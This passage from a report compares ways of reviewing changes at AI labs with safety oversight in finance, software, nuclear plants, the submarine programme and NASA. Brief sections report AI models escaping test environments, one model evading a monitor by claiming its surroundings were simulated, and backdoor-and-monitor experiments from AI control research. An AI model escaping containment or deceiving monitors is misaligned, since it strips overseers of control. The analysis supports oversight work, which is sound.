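| Chance of finding the fault (d) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
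| Harmful changes caught, out of 10 | 2 | 5.6 | 6.3 |

Reviewing every change does worst by a wide margin, even though all ten harmful changes reach a reviewer. Most of them pass review because 24 minutes is too short to find what is wrong.

The label is useful even though the teams miss three of the ten harmful changes. Seven of the 50 labelled changes are harmful, or about one in seven, compared with three of the other 950, or about one in 317. An hour spent reviewing a labelled change is therefore far more likely to be spent on a harmful one.

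Screening beats labelling by only 0.7 of a change a month, so small differences in the assumptions can reverse the ranking.

### What would reverse the order

With the other numbers unchanged, the screener has to pick out more than eight of the ten harmful changes to do better than the teams' labels. If a tired screener picked out only seven, the lab would catch 4.9. Better labelling would also favour reviewing labelled changes alone, which would catch 6.4 harmful changes if the teams correctly labelled eight. But if they labelled fewer than a quarter of the harmful changes, even the 24-minute reviews would catch more.

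A screener that flags too many harmless changes can do as much damage as one that misses harmful ones. The screener in the table sends 60 changes to full review, of which 9 are harmful and 51 are not, so it wrongly flags about 5% of the harmless ones. If that rose to 20%, the specialists would have 207 changes to study and only about an hour and a half for each. If they then found the fault in 40% of the harmful ones, they would catch 3.6, well below the result for labelling.

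Whether to review every change may depend most on the kind of fault. Some faults are easy to find if anyone looks. In Anthropic's tests, for example, checking whether the environment could reach the internet would have taken minutes. If a 24-minute review found more than 63% of faults, reviewing everything would beat both other schemes, so a short compulsory check makes sense for mistakes of this kind. A 24-minute review would not have caught the error in Mitsubishi's flow calculations, and even eight hours might not have been enough.

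Having more reviewers would also strengthen the case for wider review. With 8,000 hours a month, twenty times as many, the lab could spend eight hours on every change and catch eight of the ten. If it reviewed only labelled changes, it could catch at most seven, however many reviewers it hired, because the other three would not be labelled.

The formula gives equal weight to all harmful changes, although one might annoy some users and another might let a model escape its test environment. If teams usually recognise the worst dangers, their labels are better than r indicates. The labels could also be worse than r indicates, because teams will not label dangers they have not imagined.

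A lab would find it hard to measure r. It could fully review a random sample of the unlabelled changes, but so few of them would be harmful that it would learn slowly. If the reviewers spent a tenth of their time on the sample, they could study five unlabelled changes a month and would find a harmful one about once every six and a half years. Sampling would expose careless labelling much sooner, since a reviewer can see that a change should have been labelled safety-relevant even if they find nothing wrong with it.

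### Harm from combinations

Any of these schemes can miss harm that arises only from several changes combined, as it probably did in GPT-4o. For such harm, d is close to zero however long the review lasts, because the change under review may be harmless on its own.

Checking every pair of changes is impractical. A thousand changes make 499,500 pairs, and reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 41,000 hours. It would also miss harms that arise only from three or more changes together.

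The lab has to test the merged system instead. If it set aside 40 of its 400 hours for this, each full review under the screening scheme would shrink from about 5.3 hours to 4.6, which is probably a small loss.

### A million changes at financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live computer systems in 2019. About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, not far from the invented 1% in the model. Only 14% of these incidents affected customers, so most were fairly minor, at least for the public.

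The firms classified nearly 68,000 of the changes as "major", and these generally received more scrutiny. The label was somewhat informative, since 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, more than twice the overall rate. But major changes caused only 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents, or about 19%, and the rest came from changes not classified as major.

If r in the model were 0.19, the lab would catch only 1.5 harmful changes by reviewing labelled ones, fewer than by reviewing everything. That comparison underrates labels for two reasons. A "major" change is usually a large or disruptive one, not necessarily a dangerous one. Reviewers also presumably fixed some bad major changes before they could cause an incident. If they had stopped as many harmful major changes as they let through, major changes would have made up about a third of all harmful changes, which is still less than half the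 share assumed in the model.

The FCA was sceptical of change advisory boards, the committees many firms use to approve major changes. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA thought many boards might be coordinating changes more than checking their safety. But a low rejection rate can also mean that teams prepare carefully because they expect a board review, so by itself it is weak evidence against the boards.

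The regulator found that firms whose change governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer arrangements. Firms that released smaller changes more often also did better, possibly because a small change is easier to understand and reverse.

### DORA's case against outside approval

DORA, a research group on software delivery that is now part of Google Cloud, is much more critical of formal approval. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, about how their organisations release software. It sorted them into four performance levels based on how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they recovered from failures and what share of changes failed. Elite performers released several times a day, while low performers released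 between once a month and once every six months and typically had to repair 46–60% of their changes.

In one survey, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside body, such as a change advisory board, or a senior manager to approve significant changes. The researchers found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Their results supported the idea that extra approvals slow releases down, so that teams save up their changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, an earlier survey with more than 9,200 responses, found that outside approval greatly slowed software releases and had a negligible effect on failures.

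These findings deserve some weight, especially as people usually justify approval boards by saying they prevent failures. However, the figure of 2.6 is easy to misread because two of DORA's four measures are about speed. A board that only caused delay would lower a team's ranking without making its software any less safe.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. All the respondents answered at about the same time, and DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after failures. Some of the low performers may have had approval boards because their software kept breaking. The researchers also recruited through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on, which they acknowledge probably limited the sample to people familiar with DevOps, a movement that favours small, frequent releases. Such people might well rate heavy approval processes poorly.

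The biggest difficulty in applying the results to AI is the definition of failure. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades a service and someone has to fix it. Most of the firms surveyed did so in less than a day. An AI lab also has to worry about rare events that it cannot undo, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. A board could prevent one such event every few years without visibly changing the average failure rate.

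DORA recommends that a team member other than the author review every change before it joins the main body of code, with automated tests to catch faults early. Firms can also automatically block certain changes, such as those that would raise computing costs above a set amount. DORA's current guidance advises firms to flag high-risk changes for additional scrutiny and lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake. The advisory board would handle coordination and major business decisions instead of approving individual changes.

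DORA's advice therefore comes closest to screening every change and reviewing some in depth. But in DORA's version, the screener is a colleague on the same team, who may want the launch as much as the author does. DORA also found that people who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, so a lab may gain something just by clarifying its existing rules.

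### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) describes two routes by which changes reached those computers.

CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on new code for its sensor, the program that watches each computer for attacks. It then released the code in stages, first to its own staff, then to customers who volunteered, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, which gave the sensor new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for, went through fewer checks. The company stress-tested each new type of content at its introduction, but after that it relied mostly on an automated checker and released updates to all customers at once. It wanted to respond quickly to new methods of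 attack, and it regarded content as configuration data rather than code.

The fault had been present since February, when a new sensor version introduced a type of content with 21 inputs but the code supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the tests, and the first four content updates of this type, accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the July updates made the sensor compare that input with a specific value. The automated checker passed the update because it was written on the mistaken assumption that the code would supply all 21 inputs. The sensor then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

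CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike had sorted its changes by what they were made of, which was a poor guide to their possible effects. A few lines of data can crash a computer if the program reading them runs deep inside the operating system. An AI lab would make a similar mistake if it examined every change to a model's weights but let edits to the system prompt through without review.

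Still, the faulty code had gone through the stricter route in February and passed. The harm came from combining code and data that had each worked separately. A specialist could have read the July update for a day without suspecting the missing input, but running it on a few ordinary Windows machines would probably have revealed the problem almost immediately.

CrowdStrike now tests every content update and releases it in stages, waiting at each stage to see whether problems appear. This takes little effort and covers every change, provided that faults appear quickly. It would work less well for a chatbot that gradually encourages people's delusions, since the early users might like it.

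### Facebook's duty to review every product

In April 2020, a court approved a settlement between Facebook and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over the company's handling of personal data, which included a $5 billion penalty. The FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause* describes how Facebook had to conduct a "privacy review" of every new or modified product, service or practice before putting it into effect. The company also had to document its decisions about reducing the risks. According to an FTC fact sheet, written reviews would go to an independent assessor and to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the FTC could request them.

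Appel (2023) reported in Compliance Week, citing the FTC, that the assessor later found "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme. The agency then accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the order. These were allegations, but they illustrate why requiring a review of every product change cannot guarantee good reviews. A company can still give the reviewer too little time or information to find the problems.

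Reviewing so many changes also gives a company a strong reason to automate. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (May 2025) revealed internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, almost all of which people had previously done. According to TipRanks, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The plan included sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people.

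Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It said the change would streamline decisions and that it had invested billions of dollars in privacy. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection checks using AI* adds that products in the European Union would keep a separate review process. Meta also claimed that language models were beginning to outperform people in some areas of policy.

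A former Meta executive warned that the company was "creating higher risks", TechRepublic reported. EPIC, an American privacy campaign group, argued that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact, because that work takes expertise from several disciplines.

Meta's plan could improve its reviews if the automated decisions really were the easy ones. In the invented lab, automating 900 of the 1,000 reviews would let people spend four hours on each of the other 100 changes, up from 24 minutes. But the automated decision depends on the product team's answers to a questionnaire, so those answers act as a label. If the team doesn't realise that a feature could expose children to strangers, it may leave that out, and the AI would lack the information it needs to pass the feature to a person. Meta could test for this by having people repeat a random sample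 of the automated assessments and comparing the results.

### Whether AI reviewers make universal review affordable

An AI reviewer can examine thousands of changes without taking up specialists' time. OpenAI already monitors many of its models' actions automatically, and estimates that this uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it takes to run the models. A lab might use AI only for the first screening, or for full reviews as well.

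Using AI only for screening would help a little. In the model, it would free the 83 hours that people had spent on the five-minute checks, so the 60 full reviews could last 6.7 hours each. If this raised d from 0.7 to 0.75, the lab would catch about 6.8 of the ten harmful changes, up from 6.3. Using AI for full reviews could help much more. An AI that reviewed as well as a specialist given eight hours per change could review all 1,000 changes and catch eight of the harmful ones.

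No lab appears to have published how many harmful changes its AI reviewers catch before the changes take effect. The closest evidence comes from monitors that watch models at work, and it is mixed. OpenAI's monitors quickly caught an escape in September 2026, but Anthropic's would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model claimed its surroundings were simulated. An AI that reviews proposals could make the same mistake if it accepted the author's description of a change as harmless.

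Relying on AI reviewers carries a further risk when AI has also written the change. If the model that wrote the change missed a danger because of its training, another copy of that model may well miss it too. Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models did so even when they came from different developers. The same year, Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

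These experiments suggest that adding a second AI reviewer may achieve less than it seems to, although they did not involve reviewing changes at an AI lab. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of harmful changes. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 16% of harmful changes would get past both. If they missed exactly the same changes, 40% would still get past both, and their agreement would give the lab false confidence.

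A lab can investigate this by planting changes with known faults among the real ones and counting how many get past each reviewer. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tried something similar in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write programs that might contain a hidden backdoor, and used AI to decide which programs people should inspect. In one version, a weaker but more trusted model rated every program. In another, GPT-4 checked its own work, and the researchers mixed in programs with known backdoors to catch GPT-4 if it let them pass. The models are old now, but a lab could use the method with any reviewer, human or AI. It would measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

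## How do nuclear operators, the submarine fleet and NASA separate assurance from operations?

A manager who wants a change can still get it through after a reviewer finds a fault. Whether that happens depends largely on who employs the reviewer, what the reviewer is free to examine, and who decides when the two disagree. Nuclear operators, the US Navy's submarine programme and NASA have arranged this differently, and NASA has had to revise its arrangements more than once, after losing two space shuttles. In all three, the line organisation remains responsible for safety, and the reviewers check its work.

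### Quality assurance at American nuclear plants

American nuclear plants follow Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, a list of 18 criteria for quality assurance. Criterion I, on organisation, distinguishes doing safety-related work from checking, auditing and inspecting it (text as of August 2026, reproduced by CustomsMobile). The checkers need enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must report to a manager senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". A 2009 slide presentation held by the NRC puts this passage under the heading of independence.

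Suppose an inspector finds a doubtful weld two days before a reactor is due to restart. If the inspector's boss is also in charge of the restart, agreeing with the inspector will delay the boss's own project and make it more expensive. Under Criterion I, the inspector should report to someone who can accept the delay. "Sufficient" independence has no fixed meaning, and companies may choose their own structure as long as the people who check the work have the freedom they need and direct access to managers who can act.

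Other criteria in Appendix B separate individuals more than departments. Nobody may inspect their own work, and auditors cannot be directly responsible for the area they audit. But an engineer may check a design by someone else in the same organisation.

At a typical plant, the plant manager reports to a site vice-president, who reports to the company's chief nuclear officer. The oversight department works at the plant, but its manager usually reports to a corporate head of oversight or directly to the chief nuclear officer, rather than to the plant manager. Appendix B does not cover budgets. The company pays its own overseers, commonly from a corporate budget that the plant manager does not control.

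Oversight staff can watch work as it happens, read the plant's fault records and question the people involved. They can refuse a faulty part and can normally order a job to stop. Licensed operators, however, decide whether to shut down the reactor, so an oversight manager who thinks it should not be running has to persuade them or appeal to their superiors. Both chains of command report to the chief nuclear officer, who settles the dispute and is also responsible for how much electricity the plants produce.

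Plants also have two review committees. The on-site committee, made up mostly of the plant's department heads, advises the plant manager on proposed changes before they take effect. The off-site committee reports to the chief nuclear officer or another senior executive and often includes experts from outside the company. Under a 1976 industry standard that the NRC endorsed, only a minority of this committee's quorum can have line responsibility for running the plant.

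The off-site committee reads, among other things, the evaluations that a plant writes under 10 CFR 50.59 when it decides that a change does not need the NRC's approval. Few other groups routinely review these decisions afterwards. But the standard requires only about two meetings a year, so many changes are in service before the members read about them. Changes that the plant screened out as not needing an evaluation may never reach the committee.

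Separate oversight can miss a serious problem, as it did at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where acid ate deep into the reactor's lid. The NRC also bases its own inspectors at each plant. Workers can take concerns directly to them, and the law forbids the company to retaliate.

### British committees and internal regulators

Licence Condition 13 requires a British nuclear operator to set up a nuclear safety committee. The operator must refer certain safety matters to the committee for consideration and advice, according to *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). These matters usually include the most serious category of modifications under Licence Condition 22.

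The operator appoints and pays the members of its nuclear safety committee. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator's business. A meeting is valid only if at least five members attend, including an independent one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) approves the committee's terms of reference and receives its minutes.

The committee cannot stop a change, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must tell the regulator, ONR, and give reasons. This probably makes site directors more reluctant to overrule the committee, since ONR can refuse its consent to the change.

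ONR also expects the committee to look beyond individual proposals and take an independent view of the overall "health" of nuclear safety in the company. In its guidance on Licence Condition 13, ONR warns that checking whether an operator follows its arrangements will not necessarily show how effective the committee is. For example, a committee could meet on time and with the right number of members without ever asking difficult questions.

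Because these committees meet only occasionally, British operators also employ internal regulators, who inspect sites and assess safety cases for the company much as ONR does for the public. They usually report through a safety or assurance director and can take a problem to the chief executive without the site director's agreement. Before a major modification goes to the committee, assessors review its safety case, which they had no part in preparing. They can ask for the calculations behind it, and this kind of check might have exposed the error at San Onofre.

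The International Atomic Energy Agency sets similar requirements for all countries in *GSR Part 2*, its 2016 standard on leadership and management for safety. The standard calls for an independent review before decisions significant for safety, and for regular independent assessments of how the organisation manages safety. The assessors need direct access to senior management and enough authority to do the work, and they may not assess areas under their own line management.

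The US Department of Energy has a comparable rule for its nuclear sites, which Chan Robles reproduces. Managers must assess their own processes, and a group independent of line management must also assess the work. The group's members must be technically qualified, since even an independent reviewer may have nothing useful to say about a reactor they do not understand.

None of these rules lets managers transfer responsibility for safety to reviewers. An American operator can hire a contractor to run its quality assurance programme but remains responsible for the programme. A British operator is responsible for a modification whatever its committee advised.

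### The Navy's three submarine authorities

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy believes happened. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice seems to have blocked the air pipes.

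The shipyard had a warning from tests during *Thresher*'s last maintenance period. It used a new ultrasonic technique to check 145 of about 3,000 similar joints, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship, and found that 14% of those checked were substandard. If the untested joints were no better, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

Within two months, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of a submarine and make sure it can surface if water gets in. The Navy draws a boundary around the structures and equipment critical to these two things and records it in diagrams for each submarine. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE also doesn't try to make sure that a submarine completes its mission.

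The Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversees the building and repair of the Navy's ships, divides authority over this work among three offices:

- **Programme manager.** This officer runs the construction or overhaul of a submarine, including its cost and schedule, and is responsible for meeting the SUBSAFE requirements.
- **Technical authority.** Senior engineers set the requirements and decide whether to allow an exception to them.
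- **Safety and quality assurance office.** Its staff manage SUBSAFE and audit everyone who does work under it.

The programme manager can't relax a requirement to save time, because only the technical authority can grant a waiver. If the technical authority grants too many, the safety office can notice. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which compared NASA with the Navy in 2003, also found that the Navy kept funding authority in safety matters away from programme managers, which left SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure.

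When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents a package of evidence to a certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices in the room. Any of the three offices can stop the certification until the problem is resolved. The official must also discuss and resolve any dissenting opinions before approving the submarine. After the trials, the Navy conducts a second review before letting the submarine operate without restrictions.

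The three offices are separate from one another but not from the submarine command as a whole. The executive in charge of submarine programmes certifies new submarines, and the head of the Undersea Warfare Directorate certifies submarines after a major overhaul. In 2003 that directorate also contained the safety office, so the official who certified overhauled submarines also oversaw the safety office. The programme managers also sit on the group that defines SUBSAFE's scope.

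The Navy certifies a submarine on what it calls objective quality evidence. When workers weld a pipe inside the certification boundary, they record what they did, sign for it and attach the test results. Without that record, the Navy has no basis for certification, however good the weld is. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. Reviewers can therefore examine the records instead of relying on the shipyard's assurances.

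Assurance depends on the honesty of the people who produce the evidence. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines, while her paperwork looked complete. She pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021.

SUBSAFE's auditors check both the submarines and the organisations that work on them. In a certification audit, they examine a sample of the records and equipment on one submarine after its construction or a major overhaul. In a functional audit, they examine the working methods of a shipyard, an engineering office or the Navy's own headquarters, and watch some of the work. NASA visited the Navy to study its methods and completed the *NNBE Interim Report* in 2002, six weeks before it lost the shuttle *Columbia*. The report noted that line managers also check compliance rigorously, so the separate office is a second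 check on their work.

### What the submarine record can and cannot prove

The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. From the start of SUBSAFE to Sullivan's testimony in 2003, it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, in 1968. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause the programme would not have prevented.

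At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. But submarine design, navigation and training also improved after 1963, so SUBSAFE may not account for all of it. The earlier losses also included small, primitive boats, and some sank after collisions, which better pipe joints would not have prevented. The Navy introduced the requirements, the evidence and the separate offices together, so it is impossible to tell from the losses how much the separation contributed.

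The record also leaves out harm beyond SUBSAFE's purpose, which is to keep water out of submarines. For example, it does not count the loss of USS *Miami*, which the Navy scrapped because of damage from a fire that a shipyard worker started in 2012.

SUBSAFE has deteriorated at times. In the mid-1980s, after faults in certified equipment, the Navy reviewed the programme and found that past success had made staff complacent. They were beginning to treat the standards as goals instead of firm requirements. As part of its response, the Navy set up the independent safety and quality assurance office in 1985, so SUBSAFE went its first two decades without losing a certified submarine before this office existed. In a later lecture reported on NAVSEA's website, Sullivan described a cycle in which success leads to complacency and then to another tragedy.

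He also told Congress that he was worried about staffing. The command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but gained only 300 overall, and continued cuts threatened its ability to check submarine work properly. A reviewer with the power to stop a certification still needs enough time and knowledge to find the problems that would justify stopping it.

### Why NASA's safety staff could not challenge the shuttle programme

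*Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have proved it. Safety staff attended the important meetings and were largely silent.

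Most of the safety staff who worked on the space shuttle formally belonged to a NASA centre, such as the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and not to the shuttle programme. But the programme "bought" their services from the centre, so its budget determined how much safety work they did and paid the people who were supposed to challenge its decisions.

NASA's headquarters also had a safety office, whose head reported to the Administrator, the agency's top official. The office set policy and gave advice but did not control the safety staff at the centres. It had to sign a certificate before each shuttle flight, which gave it some formal power over launches, but it needed good information from the centres to use that power.

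Much of that information passed through one person, who held four roles across headquarters, Johnson and the shuttle programme. This person ran the shuttle division of Johnson's safety office, was the programme's manager for safety, reliability and quality assurance, and organised a safety review for headquarters before each launch. The board pointed out that this amounted to independently assessing one's own activities.

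The safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. They could accept the programme's calculations or dispute them in meetings with people who almost always knew more. When a team used a computer model to estimate the damage from the foam, the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Nobody from the safety organisation questioned the use of the model.

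The shuttle programme could also exempt itself from technical requirements. NASA listed 4,222 components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace such a component, so a waiver was not necessarily a sign of carelessness. But more than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

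NASA had received repeated warnings that its reviewers lacked independence. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office at its headquarters but left safety staff at the centres dependent on programme money. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990. In 2002 a task force reported that NASA still had no truly independent safety group able to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such a group one of three "keys" to a launch, so that the launch could not go ahead without the group's agreement.

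### The independent authority that the board wanted

The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, independently verify launch readiness, and decide which events counted as anomalies. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

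The power to define an anomaly was especially important for the foam. Pieces had hit shuttles for years, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The programme decided what counted as a safety problem, and the board wanted to give that decision to somebody else. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported in Flightglobal.

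The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA's headquarters safety office take direct control of the shuttle's safety staff and have its own funding. It also recommended an independent technical authority, which would own the engineering requirements, while the safety office would check how the programme managed its risks. The board wanted a detailed plan for the reorganisation before the shuttle flew again.

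The board based much of this on the Navy. In the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate oversight office. The board also studied the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that checks rockets for the US Air Force and is free of cost and schedule pressure. Rockets launched under this system failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The comparison is rough, because the Air Force may also have chosen more reliable rockets or spent more on preparing them.

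### What NASA built and later changed

NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. The centre carried out independent tests, analyses and reviews for programmes of all kinds, according to NASA's plan for applying the board's report to the whole agency (NASA, 2004). People with doubts could get engineering work from the centre that did not depend on the programme's own experts, but the centre did not decide whether a shuttle could fly. NASA's Diaz report, an internal study of the board's findings, treated the weak authority and independence of safety and engineering staff as a problem for the whole agency.

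NASA then created an Independent Technical Authority under its Chief Engineer. Like the Navy, NASA gave named specialists formal authority over particular technical areas, and it funded their work from outside the programmes' budgets. This was fairly close to what the board had asked for.

In the two years after Michael Griffin became Administrator in 2005, NASA moved most of this authority to its centres. Engineers, safety specialists and medical staff now act as technical authorities for their own fields. For most programmes, the line of authority runs from the Administrator through the centre directors to an engineer who works alongside the project. Programme and project managers report separately, through the headquarters office in charge of the mission.

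Under this system, the technical authorities are paid independently of the programme they check. They work closer to the project than a group at headquarters would, so they should hear about problems sooner. But they may find it harder to oppose people they see every day, and their centre has its own interest in the success of projects that bring it work. The project manager remains responsible for the project's safety.

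If a technical authority and a manager disagree, they raise the dispute together through both reporting lines until someone resolves it, and the Administrator makes the final decision if necessary. In the meantime, NASA's rules allow the manager to proceed at the project's risk. A technical authority must formally agree before NASA accepts a remaining safety risk, and if lives are at stake, the people who would bear the risk must also consent.

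### Starliner and the missing declaration

The system faced a difficult test in June 2024, when several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing believed the capsule was safe for the crew, but NASA eventually decided to bring it back empty. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after a stay of about nine months instead of the planned eight days.

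An investigation team appointed by NASA reported in February 2026 that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden concerns about technical problems, according to Aerospace America. Scientific American reported that NASA's own decisions and leadership were partly to blame. Administrator Jared Isaacman acknowledged in a NASA statement that Boeing had built the capsule but NASA had accepted it and launched the astronauts. According to The Space Review, he said the most troubling failure was not in the hardware.

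The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, faulted NASA for not formally declaring a mishap or a "high visibility close call" after Starliner's thrusters failed. Panel member Charles Precourt said this left it unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. A declaration would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation. NASA therefore had a separate office ready to take over, but only if somebody classified the event correctly.

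The panel made this criticism partly with hindsight. Its report on 2024 had commended NASA's handling of the mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The final decision to return the capsule empty is also some evidence that people with doubts could win an argument at NASA, at least once the danger was public.

NASA reported in February 2026 that the panel's 2025 annual report listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with staffing, budgets and the way it buys spacecraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* adds that the panel wanted stronger oversight as NASA moves from owning spacecraft to buying services from companies. When a company designs the capsule, its engineers know far more about it than NASA's reviewers, who may see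 only what the contract entitles them to see.

### One disputed valve under each system

The table compares the arrangements. The nuclear entries describe common practice, which varies between companies.

| Arrangement | Reviewers report to | Who pays them | What they can stop | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear plant | Corporate head of oversight or chief nuclear officer | The operator | Faulty parts and jobs | Chief nuclear officer |
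| British nuclear site | Safety or assurance director; the committee advises the operator | The operator | Usually nothing directly, but ONR can withhold consent | The operator, after telling ONR if it rejects the committee's advice |
| SUBSAFE | Submarine command, separately from the programme manager | The Navy, outside the programme manager's control | Certification for sea | Technical authority on requirements; certifying official on the submarine |
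| NASA's shuttle programme in 2003 | Mostly the centre | Largely the shuttle programme | Little in practice | Shuttle managers |
| NASA since about 2007 | Centre or headquarters, separately from the project | NASA, outside the project's budget | Acceptance of a safety risk | Successive levels of managers, up to the Administrator |

Suppose a replacement valve arrives without the certificate showing its alloy. It has passed a pressure test, and a properly documented valve would take three weeks, so the manager wants to install this one now. A reviewer objects because the wrong alloy could pass the test and crack a year later.

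At an American nuclear plant, a quality inspector would put the valve on hold until engineers decided what to do with it. They might identify the alloy with a portable scanner and accept the valve within a day. If the inspector disagreed, the oversight manager could take the dispute to the chief nuclear officer. The company would probably settle the matter internally, and the off-site committee might read about it months later.

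The result at a British plant would depend on how much harm the valve's failure could cause. If it could lead to a serious release of radioactivity, the operator might have to prepare a safety case, have it independently assessed, consult the nuclear safety committee and obtain ONR's agreement. Waiting three weeks for the other valve could well be quicker. A less important valve would need only a short internal review.

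A submarine valve that keeps seawater out would be inside the SUBSAFE boundary. Without the valve's certificate, the programme manager would have no evidence to present, and the successful pressure test would not make up for it. The technical authority could examine the risk and grant a waiver, but the safety office could still object at certification. The submarine would most likely stay in dock until a valve with a certificate arrived, even if the first one was sound.

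In the shuttle programme of 2003, the manager could have approved a waiver without going outside the programme. A safety engineer could have objected, but would have been arguing with the organisation that funded their job, probably without a laboratory to test the metal. The engineer might have had to prove that the valve was dangerous before anyone would delay the work, as with the foam.

At NASA today, the engineering authority would have to agree before the agency accepted the risk. But the manager could install the valve and keep building the spacecraft while the dispute went up to more senior people. By the time the dispute reached the Administrator, the valve might be behind fuel lines and wiring, and replacing it could take far longer than three weeks. The reviewer would have the same formal authority as at the start, but it would be much harder to use.

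All of these disputes begin when somebody notices that a certificate is missing. The Navy makes people more likely to notice by requiring signed records for all work inside the SUBSAFE boundary, whether or not anyone thinks the work is risky. This requirement is practical because the boundary covers only part of the submarine.

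## Does separating reviewers from operations make safety better?

Nuclear operators, the US Navy and NASA all separated their reviewers from operations while making other reforms, so we cannot tell from their safety records how much the separation achieved. Randomised experiments can isolate causes better. In the most useful one, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator in Gujarat, India, to change how pollution auditors got their work and their pay (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

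### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit each factory three times a year to measure its wastewater and boiler emissions, and they send their report to both the factory and the regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose a client.

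The usual price suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000.

The researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said;
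- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning the factory or the auditor;
- in the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeated ones earned more.

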